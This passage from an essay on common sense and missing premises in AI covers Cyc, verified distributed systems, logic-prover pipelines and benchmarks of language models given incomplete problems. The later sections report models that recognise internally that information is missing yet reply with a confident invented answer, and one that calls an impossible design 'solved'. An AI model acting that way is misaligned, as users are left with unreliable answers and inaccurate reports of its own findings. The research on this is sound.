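A student who gets 7.4 sees that it is absurd and rechecks the calculation. The pilot's organizers at first took the programs' failure to do this as a sign that they couldn't reason about their own reasoning. But one could also call it missing knowledge. A rule that an acid in pure water must have a pH below 7 would have caught the error, and a condition on the shortcut would have prevented it. On the similar question of when chemists may use approximations, the organizers decided that the programs lacked knowledge of chemists' methods.

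So whether more facts would have helped depends partly on what counts as a fact. The organizers concluded that their classification needed finer and more precise categories. SRI's report doesn't give the share of marks lost to each cause either, so we can't tell from it how well the program would have done with complete knowledge and the same reasoning methods.

### Facts and their use

Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque, who had both worked on knowledge representation for decades, think Lenat addressed only part of the problem. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021), they agree with him that expert systems failed at the edges of their subjects because they lacked everyday facts, and that it made sense to collect those facts. One of their examples is that you can't pick something up unless you're near it. A similar fact would have prevented Green's monkey from pushing a box from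 across the room.

But they argue that knowing a vast number of such facts is not the same as having common sense, which they define as the ability to "make effective use of ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" in achieving practical goals. In 2019, Lenat published an article about the complicated inferences Cyc could make about *Romeo and Juliet*. Brachman and Levesque point out that Lenat chose the question and the limits of the task himself, and that Cyc had no use for the answer. They compare such programs to calculators. A user enters some facts, presses a button, and gets a conclusion.

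The cholera patient illustrates their objection. If we added the three premises about water loss to MYCIN, it would still work backward from its rule about organisms that need treatment. No step checks whether the patient will live for two weeks, so the program would never use the new premises. It would print the same recommendation as before, even though one could now prove that the treatment may fail. A doctor would think to ask the question because she can see the patient getting worse.

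Brachman and Levesque think common sense mainly comes into play when something unexpected happens. Most of what people do is routine. When surprised, they use past experience to explain what happened or to decide what to do next. If that doesn't work, they stop and think harder. A program would need to notice that its routine had gone wrong, find relevant experience, and recognize when to give up on an approach. Brachman and Levesque found little work in AI on how these abilities fit together.

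Lenat could have answered that Cyc was always more than a list of facts. He had planned from the start to include methods for reasoning efficiently, and Brachman and Levesque acknowledge that by 2019 it had more than 1,100 special inference procedures. People can also write down advice about when to use a fact. For example, someone could enter in Cyc the rule "Before recommending a slow treatment, check whether the patient will survive that long."

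That answer is only partial, because the rule has to cover the right situations, and listing those is the qualification problem again. Brachman and Levesque offer a list of research questions, not a working program. They give good reasons to think that facts alone aren't enough, but they don't test whether the architecture they want would do better with the same facts.

### What would count as a test

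Lenat's defenders could always say that Cyc needed more facts. We would need to know how quickly the gaps in Cyc's knowledge were closing to tell whether that was a reasonable hope or an excuse.

Suppose an everyday question needs ten premises, and Cyc has each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it has all ten is p¹⁰, so Cyc can answer about 35% of such questions if p is 0.9 and about 90% if p is 0.99. A knowledge base may therefore perform poorly for years and then improve quickly near the end, so poor results in 1994 were compatible with Lenat's hypothesis.

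Getting from 0.9 to 0.99 means removing nine-tenths of the gaps, and the number of entries this takes depends on how quickly new entries reduce the share of missing premises. If doubling the knowledge base halves that share, a million axioms would have to grow to 10 million, a number Cyc passed. But the most common facts may be quick to enter, and each of the rest may matter very rarely. If halving the share takes ten times as many entries, the million axioms would have to grow about 2,100-fold, to 2.1 billion. No company could write that many at the rate people wrote Cyc's.

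This would not have been hard to measure. Every two years, outsiders could have written a few hundred everyday questions, kept them secret, and recorded how many Cyc answered without new entries. Each round would need new questions, since the team could fill the gaps that the old ones had revealed. For each failure, someone could then add the missing fact and ask again. The problem was missing knowledge if Cyc could now use the fact to answer, and inference if it still gave no answer or took hours to find one. Pratt's unused list could have been the first round. Cycorp doesn't seem to have published any such series, and for most of its history outsiders couldn't run the full program.

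The available evidence is mostly unfavourable to Lenat. Cyc took about 2,000 person-years of work, near the middle of the range he and his colleagues had estimated, so it got roughly the resources it was supposed to need. Lenat had also expected that once Cyc had enough hand-written knowledge, it would learn the rest by reading, with people helping only when it got stuck. That would have been clear evidence that the method worked, but people were still entering knowledge by hand decades later.

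Cyc's commercial history doesn't help his case much either. Cycorp survived for decades, which is unusual for a small technology company, and before 2010 probably about half of its money came from military and intelligence agencies. But Cyc's known commercial uses were ordinary expert-system work, combining databases, and finding information, and larger companies also sold all three. No public evidence shows that Cyc's common sense gave its customers an advantage, though much of the work was secret, so such evidence may exist.

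Everyday facts are easier to maintain than R1's rules about computers, half of which changed every year. The fact that dead people stay dead, for example, never needs updating, so upkeep alone would not have stopped Cyc from being finished.

This evidence makes it unlikely that a team of Cycorp's size could have finished the job by hand, but everyday knowledge may still help against brittleness. Language models learn a great deal of it from text, and they can answer questions like Pratt's without anyone entering the fact that bread isn't a drink. Their success supports Lenat's belief that broad knowledge matters, but it removes most of the reason to collect that knowledge by hand.

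### After Cyc

Some researchers still want a store of knowledge that people can read and check. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) write that the goal of a comprehensive knowledge resource like Cyc "still persists in AI". The paper's 32 authors include members of both the SRI and Cycorp teams in Project Halo, and Vladimir Lifschitz, who worked on the shooting problem. They want many groups to build the new resource together, whereas a single company controlled Cyc.

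SRI's engineers had been slow and had made mistakes because they didn't know chemistry, so Halo's organizers had also decided to develop tools in the next phase that would let chemists enter their knowledge themselves. This would probably prevent errors like the one about Lewis acids. But it wouldn't necessarily reveal an assumption that every chemist makes, and MYCIN's doctors had often been unable to explain their own rules.

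Lenat's last proposal was to combine Cyc with language models. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus set it out in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), which appeared a month before Lenat died. They listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, including explaining its reasoning, keeping track of contexts and withdrawing conclusions when it learns more. They thought language models were fluent and had broad knowledge but reasoned unreliably, while Cyc reasoned reliably but was hard to talk to and still lacked much knowledge. A language model could translate English into CycL and suggest new entries for people to check. Cyc could produce true statements for training language models and check the models' output.

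Checking a statement is easier than answering a question in that Cyc doesn't have to find the statement itself, but it still needs the relevant premises. Suppose a language model writes that bread is a drink, and the 1994 version of Cyc checks the sentence. If Cyc rejects only what contradicts its knowledge base, it accepts the sentence, because it has no premises that rule it out. If Cyc rejects everything it can't prove, it catches this mistake but also rejects the true statement that people die without food.

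## Verified software and language models paired with theorem provers

Lenat and Marcus wanted Cyc to check statements written by a language model. Programmers already used theorem provers for a narrower task, checking that a program does what it should. They write a specification, a formal description of how the program must behave and what it may assume about its surroundings, such as the network and the disk. A prover then checks that the code meets the specification. More recently, researchers have paired provers with language models. The model translates an English text into logic, and the prover works out what follows.

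A proof about software succeeds even if one of its assumptions is false, and the problem appears only when the program runs. When a language model translates a text into logic for a theorem prover, the proof usually fails, because the translation leaves out something that every reader knows.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several computers so that the data stay available if one fails. The protocols that keep the copies in agreement are hard to program, so the developers had written proofs that their code was correct and had a computer check them.

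The researchers read the code and the specifications, looking for assumptions that might be false. They also wrote a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and produced spurious system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | the server applies a duplicated packet twice |
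| Specification | 2 | no requirement to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | a crashed prover counts as a successful proof |
| Protocols | 0 | |

The researchers found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, although they searched for them specifically and spent more than eight months on the work. Bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs in one year. Those systems are larger and have many more users, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but the proofs seem to have prevented bugs in the part they covered.

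Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang, which people notice. The other two caused silent failures. One was in Chapar, whose algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. In one test, a client stored a placeholder and then replaced it with a question, and a second client read the question and stored a reply. The network then delivered the placeholder a second time, Chapar applied it again, and a third client saw the reply but not the question. Chapar's developers answered that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as their specification assumes. McCarthy had defended the airport example in much the same way, saying that the logic was sound even though nobody could guarantee the premises.

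The other silent failure was in Verdi. After a crash, a Verdi server reloads its last saved snapshot and then a log of later operations. If the server failed to open the snapshot file for any reason, the code treated the file as nonexistent. A temporary shortage of memory could therefore make a server restart without the snapshot's data and answer requests as if that data had never existed. This is another case of negation as failure, although the code was not written as a logic program.

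Even verified code could crash. One function in Verdi ran out of memory when it had to list more than 500,000 requests for a computer that had fallen behind. The proof covered which requests belonged on the list but not how much memory was needed to build it. The developers could have added a condition about memory, but a real computer can fail in many other ways, so the qualification problem applies here too.

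The worst tool bug hid crashes in the prover. IronFleet's build program read the verifier's output to find out whether a proof had succeeded. If the underlying prover crashed, the verifier printed one message reporting zero errors and then a second about the crash. The build program stopped reading after the first, so it accepted any program, even one that asserted something false. The copy of the prover that came with IronFleet crashed every time because of incompatible libraries, which is how Fonseca and colleagues discovered the bug.

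### What a specification leaves out

Suppose a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter, gets no reply, and sends the request again. If the first request arrived, the server should ignore the second. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn this behavior off, and the altered program still passed verification. They also proved from the specification alone that a single operation could leave the counter at any value.

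IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug. They knew about the omission, and as they understood the formal requirement, the system did not have to ignore repeated requests. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. But a programmer who built a bank's software on IronFleet might have understood the requirement differently, and the successful proof would not have corrected the misunderstanding.

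The seven-line change led the researchers to write a tool that searches for such omissions by disabling random pieces of a program and running the verifier again. If the program still passes, the specification probably doesn't require what the disabled code did. For three IronFleet functions, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to find a change that disabled the check for repeated requests.

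This method can only reveal a missing requirement that the programmers met anyway. If they had forgotten about repeated requests altogether, there would have been no code to disable. Similarly, the ONCOCIN checker could not find a gap involving a quantity that no rule mentioned.

That limit matters more when a language model writes both the code and the specification. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the protocols' good record partly to redundancy, because verified code goes wrong only if its developers make a mistake in the code and a matching one in the specification or the tools. This is unlikely if the two mistakes are independent. But if a model writes the code and the specification from an English request for a counter, and the request doesn't mention repeated messages, the code may add 1 twice for a repeated message, the specification may allow it, and the proof will succeed. The researchers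 recommended that someone other than the specification's writer provide its tests. A second model working from the same English request might not be independent enough.

### Harry and *Walden*

In the LINC system (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023), a language model translated each problem into first-order logic ten times. The theorem prover Prover9 returned "true", "false" or "uncertain" for each translation, and LINC took the most common answer.

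One of their examples has two sentences: when a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge, and Harry read the book *Walden*. The question is whether Harry gains knowledge. The translation they print is, in slightly simplified notation:

```
Person(x) and Reads(x, y) and Book(y)  →  Gains(x, Knowledge)
Reads(Harry, Walden)
```

The prover can use the rule only if Harry is a person, he reads *Walden*, and *Walden* is a book. Of these facts, the translation includes only that he reads *Walden*. The text never states that Harry is a person, because no reader needs to be told, so the translation doesn't contain Person(Harry). The prover can't prove that Harry gains knowledge or that he doesn't, so it returns "uncertain".

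Olausson and colleagues use the example to show the effect of unstated background knowledge. But the printed translation also lacks Book(Walden), although the text calls *Walden* a book. Adding only Person(Harry) would therefore leave the answer uncertain. They describe this loss of stated information with another example, in which the model turned "Nazi German politician" into the single property NaziGermanPolitician, so the prover could not conclude that the man was German.

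The LINC paper compared LINC with GPT-4 reasoning in English on 182 problems from FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts. GPT-4 also produced LINC's translations in this comparison.

| | LINC with GPT-4 | GPT-4 reasoning in English |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "uncertain" | 57% | 41% |
| Correct when it answered "true" or "false" | 93% | 81% |
| Share of true-or-false problems it solved | 60% | 75% |
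| Correct overall | 72.5% | 75.3% |

The overall difference was not statistically significant, but the two methods made different mistakes. Olausson and colleagues explain that the translations often lost information but rarely added anything false. Because first-order logic is monotonic, these translations led LINC to miss more answers but give fewer false ones. LINC with GPT-4 was right 98.3% of the time on ProofWriter, a set of computer-generated problems that state the premises the proof needs.

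LINC's answer "Uncertain" is a level 2 report. It can mean either that the text leaves the question open or that the translation into logic lost something. When QA3 printed INSUFFICIENT INFORMATION, users could check that message against the axioms they had typed, but someone who gives LINC an English text may never look at the logic.

Some problems were faulty before any translation. The researchers removed 22 of FOLIO's 204 test problems because of errors. Of the 21 problems in the remaining set that both methods got wrong, 16 turned out to be ambiguous or incorrectly specified. So experts also leave things out when they write logic problems, or at least write things that others read differently.

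### Letting the language model fill the gap

GPT-4 could easily have supplied the fact that Harry is a person, since language models have seen vast amounts of text about people. ARGOS, a system that Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues (2026), in *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic*, describe, asks a language model for such facts whenever the prover gets stuck:

1. A solver tries to prove the statement and its negation. If both attempts fail, it lists the simple facts that do follow from the premises.
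2. The model receives one or two of these facts and completes a rule that starts from them.
3. The same model scores the rule, once for whether it is common sense and once for whether it is relevant.
4. If both scores are above 0.3, ARGOS adds the rule to the premises and the solver tries again.

In each round, the model also votes five times on the answer itself. ARGOS accepts the winning answer only if its majority is large enough, and requires a smaller majority in later rounds.

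According to the text in the paper's example, the arctic fox's coat turns white in winter. The system must judge whether this is because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. ARGOS adds that a white fox reflects the sun, that a fox which reflects the sun doesn't absorb it, and that if a white fox doesn't absorb the sun, white doesn't either. The solver can now reject the proposed explanation. The last rule generalises from a single fox to the colour white, which is poor reasoning even though the conclusion is right.

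The researchers tested ARGOS on problems from which they had removed some background knowledge. With the small model Llama 3 8B, ARGOS got 81% of FOLIO problems right, compared with 71% for a vote among 20 answers from the same model without a solver. A system that only translated the problems and ran a solver on them got 43%. On CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships, ARGOS scored 78% with a larger Llama model, compared with 69% for voting.

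Some of the rules ARGOS considered were false. A person reviewed 50 of the rules the model proposed for FOLIO and found that the common-sense test had classified 76% of them correctly. The other 24% may include both true rules the test rejected and false rules it accepted. For FOLIO, the test checks whether a rule seems contradictory, because some rules are hard to judge out of context. One of the paper's examples is the rule that if Rina is a student, then Rina likes coffee. That rule isn't contradictory, so it could pass. Reiter would have treated it as a default, which a program withdraws when it learns that Rina hates coffee, but ARGOS adds it as an ordinary premise.

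On CLUTRR, the researchers could measure the harm directly because they had the complete rules about families. Adding ARGOS's rules to the full problem never changed the problem's logical answer. Yet compared with voting alone, ARGOS changed 112 wrong answers to right ones and 35 right answers to wrong ones. This can happen because many of its final answers come from the model's votes, not from a proof. Without the votes, its FOLIO score fell from 81% to 59%. The same group noted in a later paper that true but useless rules sometimes mislead the model.

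That later paper, *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues, 2026), also questions an assumption behind ARGOS. The first paper assumed that all common-sense facts are consistent with one another and with the premises, and proved from this that every set of added facts sufficient to settle a statement gives the same answer. If one set made the statement true and another made it false, the two sets together would contradict the premises.

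But people disagree about common sense. The second paper uses the question of whether to bring a gift to a birthday party when the invitation doesn't mention gifts. Its system, PACS, samples several sets of beliefs L₁ to L_K, each of which lets the solver reach a verdict on a statement c from the text S. It then calculates the share of these sets that make c true:

(1/K) × the number of sets Lₖ for which S and Lₖ together prove c.

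If the share is above one half, PACS answers "true". It scored 88% on FOLIO with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 80% for ARGOS. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 82% and 78%, a difference that could be due to chance. These are older open models, so the scores don't show how much help today's best models would need.

If 13 of 20 belief sets support bringing a gift, a user who sees only "true" doesn't learn that the other seven led to the opposite conclusion, or which belief changed the result. STUDENT was more useful in this respect because it printed its assumptions. The sampled beliefs also come from one language model, and the researchers compared the results with the answers supplied with each test set, not with a survey of what people believe.

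The FOLIO problems show how a useful background premise can be false. To create gaps, annotators replaced some words with near-synonyms, such as "professor" with "teacher". The proof then needs the premise that someone is a professor if and only if they are a teacher. This premise restores the answer to one puzzle, but in a permanent knowledge base it would imply that every primary school teacher is a professor.

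### Missing hypotheses in formal mathematics

Language models now translate mathematics into languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The checker guarantees that the proof proves the formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

Textbooks often state an assumption once and rely on it for many pages. Suppose a chapter on rings (structures with addition and multiplication) begins by announcing that the order of multiplication never matters, and 20 pages later gives the formula

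(a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b².

If a model translates only the formula (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² and states it for all rings, the resulting statement is false. In general, (a + b)² is a² + ab + ba + b², and ab and ba differ for some 2 × 2 matrices. A prover cannot derive the formula or its negation from the ring axioms alone, because the formula holds in some rings and fails in others. SRI's engineers similarly omitted a premise in Project Halo when they took for granted that ionic equations are about chemicals in solution.

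Other hypotheses are needed in the formal language but not on paper. In ordinary arithmetic, n − 1 + 1 = n for every natural number n. In Lean, however, subtraction between natural numbers never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 is 0, and the left side equals 1 when n = 0. The statement is therefore false without the hypothesis that n is at least 1. A prover that looks only for a proof will never find one, however capable it is, but a prover that also looks for a disproof can refute the statement by trying n = 0.

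The same rule about subtraction can make a false claim provable. The statement "if n − 5 < 0, then n > 100" is false for ordinary integers, since n − 5 < 0 means that n is less than 5. But for Lean's natural numbers, n − 5 is never negative, so the hypothesis can't be true and any conclusion follows from it. Lean would accept a proof, and someone who saw only that the proof had passed would have no reason to suspect the translation.

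### Countermodels

Provers today have better tools for locating a gap than the Logic Theorist had. Its message about theorem 2.31 meant only that it had run out of time or memory. One tool now available looks for a countermodel, a situation in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If a countermodel exists, the premises can't prove the conclusion, however long the prover searches.

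For the printed translation about Harry, a countermodel needs only a few objects. In it, Harry has read *Walden*, gains no knowledge, and is not a person. A user who sees that last item will spot the missing premise. If she adds Person(Harry) and searches again, *Walden* will not be a book in the next countermodel. Once she adds Book(Walden), no countermodel is left and the prover finds its proof. Her exchange with the program is a little like McCarthy's with the man who kept thinking of bridges and sea monsters, but hers has to end because the rule has only three conditions.

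A countermodel comes close to a level 3 report, but a person still has to notice which part of it is absurd. For a large knowledge base, the countermodel may list thousands of facts, and many of them may be strange but irrelevant. For example, the program might make Knowledge a person who reads Harry, since no premise forbids it.

Countermodels can also be infinite, and a tool that looks only for finite ones won't find those. This may have been an obstacle with the Process Specification Language (PSL), a set of axioms that lets manufacturing programs exchange information about processes. PSL represents possible sequences of events as a tree that can be infinite. *Reasoning About Changes* (Chui, 2011) used Prover9 to test whether PSL's axioms imply that facts change only when some activity takes place, an idea closely related to the frame problem.

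Chui had a proof by hand, but Prover9 kept reaching its 60-second limit on the second half. A time-out could mean that the statement was wrong, that an axiom was missing, or that the search was too hard. So she gave the prover smaller statements, often reversing them when they failed. In PSL, successor(a, o) is the event in which activity a comes directly after event o, and a generator is an activity that can begin the tree. Prover9 quickly proved that if a is a generator and o is in the tree, then successor(a, o) is in the tree. It timed out on the reverse, that if successor(a, o) is in the tree, then a must be a generator. This led her to the missing axiom:

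successor(a, o) is in the tree → a is a generator and o is in the tree.

Chui concluded that nobody could prove the principle without this axiom. Time-outs can't establish that, and she had also obtained a proof of a reworded second half before adding the axiom. But her method worked where the prover's output didn't show what was missing, and it required a person who could guess which small statements ought to be provable.

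### Searching for the missing premise

Abduction is the search for a premise that would complete a proof. For example, a program can work backward from "Harry gains knowledge" to the rule, check its three conditions, and print the two it can't prove. Unlike the debugging procedure for the penicillin program, abduction doesn't need a person to say beforehand that the answer should be "true". The program could also look for premises that would prove the opposite and show the user both lists.

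Many premises would complete the proof. Adding "Harry gains knowledge" would do so immediately, and so would a rule that anyone who reads anything gains knowledge. A program therefore needs a way to choose plausible premises, and language models can help.

Researchers now test and train language models on finding missing facts. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abduction in language models, includes test instructions that give the model some facts and rules and a statement that doesn't follow from them. In one version, the model must list every fact that would on its own make the statement provable, or answer "None". *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) describes a training method with a similar task, in which the missing fact may prove or disprove the statement.

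A model could score well on such a task without being able to find gaps in general. The instructions reveal that something is missing, and most versions also reveal that it is exactly one fact, not a rule. In the printed translation about Harry, two facts are missing, so the only single fact that would complete the proof is the conclusion itself. In Ben's case, the missing premise was a rule, and the program's output gave no sign that anything was missing.

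Any premise that a person or a model adds also needs a check for consistency with the other premises. In classical logic, contradictory premises prove every statement. Suppose a text contains the facts that Rina is a student, that she hates coffee, and that nobody who hates coffee likes it. If a model adds the rule that students like coffee, the prover can prove that Rina is a millionaire, and also that she isn't. A program that tries to prove the statement first, as QA3 did, would answer "yes" without trying to prove its negation.

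To check for this, a program can use the prover to search for a contradiction, or look for a situation where all the premises are true, which would show that they are consistent. Either check would catch the coffee rule here, because the text mentions Rina's dislike of coffee. If the text didn't mention it, the rule would pass and the prover would conclude that Rina likes coffee.

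## Language models on questions with a premise removed

LINC returned "uncertain" for the problem about Harry because its prover couldn't complete a proof. A language model working alone doesn't need a proof, so it can give an answer even when the question doesn't determine one. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how often models do this by removing information needed for the answer from problems with known answers.

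### Olivia's score

In *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026), Tong, Zhang and colleagues alter a problem about a contest with ten questions. A correct answer earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 2. Olivia answers all ten and scores 29. If c of her answers are correct, then

5c − 2(10 − c) = 29,

which gives c = 7. The altered problem states only that correct answers add points and wrong answers subtract them. If a correct answer earns a points and a wrong one loses b, then

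c = (29 + 10b) / (a + b).

The answer is still 7 with 5 and 2, but it is 3 with 12 and 1, so the problem no longer has a single answer.

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a premise as missing if the full set of premises implies exactly one answer to the question and the set without that premise does not.

Tong and colleagues sort the possible replies into five categories and score them from 0 to 100. For Olivia's problem, they would look like this:

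| Reply | Category | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "7" | silent hallucination | 0 |
| "Assuming 5 points and 2 points, 7" | explicit assumption | 25 |
| "The problem doesn't give enough information" | abstention | 50 |
| "(29 + 10b) / (a + b)" | conditional answer | 75 |
| "How many points is each answer worth?" | asking | 100 |

The bare "7" is a level 1 failure and the abstention is a level 2 report. The last two replies reach level 3 because they show which quantities are missing, much as STUDENT did when it asked for more information. The order is partly a matter of taste, since some users prefer the formula to another question. Most other studies score only whether the model withheld a definite answer.

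Researchers can make a missing premise easier or harder to notice. Fan and colleagues built 300 problems by putting the wrong question after a story. In one, Paco eats some cookies and the question is how many pencils "she" has. Tong and colleagues sometimes make the gap harder to notice by weakening a premise instead of deleting it. Their six kinds of alteration include replacing an exact relationship with a vague one and narrowing a definition until it no longer covers the case in the question.

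### Picking the missing fact from a list

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether a model can choose the right question from a list. Each problem lacks exactly one value needed to solve it. In the simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem asks how many she has now. The model should ask how many she had at first. Its other options are to ask how many she ate, which the problem already states, or to reply that it needs no further information.

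QuestBench tested models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best scored over 80% on school mathematics but under 50% on logic puzzles and on plans for stacking blocks. In a logic puzzle, the model gets rules about a character called Alice, for example that she is stubborn if she is jittery and strange, and has to find the one further fact that would settle whether she is, say, pleasant.

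Part of the difference may come from the length of the lists of options, which average about 4 in mathematics, 38 in logic and 46 in planning. But the models often chose the wrong question even when they could solve the complete version of the problem. Once someone has written down the rules, a simple program can find the missing premise by trying each option in turn, or by working backward from the goal as MYCIN did.

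### Longer answers and fewer abstentions

Fan and colleagues compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which are trained to write out their working at length before answering. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025. The table gives results for 582 school problems, each with one number removed. Length is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Model | Type | Length, complete problem | Length, number removed | Abstained when incomplete |
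|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ordinary | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | ordinary | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek's version of Qwen2.5-32B | reasoning | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | reasoning | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| o3-mini | reasoning | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| o1 | reasoning | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |

When a premise was removed, the ordinary models wrote about as much as before, while the reasoning models wrote two to four times as much. In an extreme case, DeepSeek R1 received only the question "What is the value of a?" It worked for several minutes and answered 2.

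The two Qwen models make the best comparison because they share a base model. The one DeepSeek trained on worked solutions from R1 abstained about half as often as the other. But o1, also a reasoning model, abstained more often than any other model on these problems, so long reasoning doesn't have to end in an invented answer.

Both models also abstained more often when the missing information was easier to notice. GPT-4o abstained on 96% of the problems with a mismatched question, and R1 abstained on 84%. On competition problems with a premise removed, GPT-4o abstained on 15% and R1 on 4%.

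*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of questions. It tests 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should decline to answer. Some of these have no known answer or rest on a false assumption. Others lack necessary information, such as how much prednisone to give a dog when the vet prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram but the dog's weight is not given. To make mathematics and science questions unanswerable, the researchers deleted everything before the final question.

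Larger models did barely better than smaller ones. Two reasoning models, built from Llama and Qwen models, abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. Letting them write more usually made their answers more accurate but made them worse at abstaining. Another language model classified which replies were abstentions, and it agreed with human judges 88% of the time. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the 24% drop is harder to explain by classification errors.

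### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined what reasoning models write before inventing an answer. They created 1,311 incomplete problems by removing either a premise or the question itself from existing ones. One reads, in full, "A bicycle is traveling. What is the bicycle's speed expressed in inches per second?"

Five models from the first half of 2025 asked for information in about a quarter of cases when given only the problem, and in about half when the prompt invited them to ask.

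Two of the models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Plus, made their working available. When a premise was missing and the model failed to ask about it, the working still included a recognition that it should ask in 19% to 28% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. In one case, the working included a description of asking for more details as the best approach and a draft question, which was the start of a level 3 report. The reply gave a solution without asking anything, so a user who read only the reply got a silent failure.

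In about three-quarters of the failures, the model dealt with the gap in its working, for example by assuming a value. The true share may be higher, because the researchers checked only the first ten steps of longer workings. Another 2025 study, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, similarly reports that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not.

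Tong and colleagues report a result that supports the same conclusion. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B only to give correct answers, then tested it on a separate set of unanswerable word problems. It scored 9 out of 100 on their scale, which means it abstained on at most 18% of the problems. When they added a sentence to each question telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, it scored 74 on a separate measure of admitting ignorance. The model could evidently detect many of the gaps but didn't report them unless the prompt offered that option.

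None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. The closest evidence for newer models comes from problems that are impossible rather than incomplete. In October 2026, Yang and Wang gave 12 models problems about steel beams and spinning disks (*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, 2026). In the impossible problems, the load would make the beam collapse or the speed would burst the disk, so one of the requested quantities did not exist.

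Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible problems, and GPT-6 Astra rejected 69. None of them rejected any of the 70 possible problems. Claude Opus 5, a slightly older model, rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams in the main test, although it calculated the collapse load accurately when asked for that alone. In some replies it stated that the load was too high but still gave the status "solved". When Yang and Wang gave it new designs and asked only whether the load or speed was possible, it rejected every impossible one.

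The beam problems also omitted a premise. Two sections of different strength meet at the middle support, and the problems didn't state which one sets the limit. If the stronger section does, 14 of the 20 supposedly impossible beams are possible. When Yang and Wang stated the rule, Opus 5 still rejected only 4 of the 20, so the omission explains only a small part of the failures.

The newest models' near-perfect scores are encouraging, but the models may not do as well when a premise is missing. A model can detect an impossible load by calculating the limit and comparing the load with it, but no calculation produces a contradiction in the question about Olivia's contest.

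### Training models to ask

Tong and colleagues collected 274 altered problems, checked by people, in their Missing-Premise Benchmark. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored highest of the existing models they listed, at 20, and the others scored between 4 and 12. A program that always answered "I don't know" would score 50. GPT-5 graded all the replies, including its own, but human graders agreed with it on about 98% of a sample.

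They then trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of replies that earn higher rewards. About 30% of the training problems were incomplete. On these, the reward was 1 for asking for the missing premise, 0.6 for a conditional answer, 0.3 for declining to answer, −0.3 for assuming a premise and saying so, and −1 for inventing one without saying so. The table compares how models trained this way and in other ways did on the 274 problems.

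| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8 | 29.2 | 3.3 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 8.7 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Reward for correct answers and "I don't know" | 48.7 | 49.4 | 51.3 |
| Reward for asking, conditional answers and abstention | 51.7 | 57.2 | 53.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from learning to abstain, and the more detailed rewards add between 2 and 8 points. Even that comparison favours the new method, because its rewards rank replies in the same order as the test. Qwen3-8B was slightly less accurate on complete school problems, at 91.5%, compared with 93.9% after training on correct answers only.

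Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, used a conversation for training instead of a single reply. Their method, GRIL, works like this:

1. The model receives a problem that may be incomplete.
2. If it tries to solve an incomplete one, it gets negative feedback and no reward.
3. If it replies that information is missing, it earns a reward, which halves with each turn it has delayed.
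4. The training program then supplies the missing sentence, and the model earns a larger reward for solving the problem.

The model loses points if it asks for information about a complete problem, since otherwise it could learn to ask every time. In April 2026, Qiu and colleagues reported how often four small models detected a missing premise in school problems:

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, with a warning in the prompt | After GRIL |
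|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.6% | 45.7% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.0% | 81.5% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.2% | 79.2% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.6% | 88.9% | 96.5% |

For three of the four models, a warning that the problem might lack information accounted for most of the improvement in detecting missing premises. Training helped more with solving the problems afterward. Qwen2.5-3B solved 73.5% of them after GRIL training and 54.9% with only the warning.

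The model signals a missing premise by printing "insufficient information", the phrase that SIR and QA3 used in the 1960s. The training program already has the deleted sentence and supplies it, but a real user would have to work out what to add.

### Why models answer anyway

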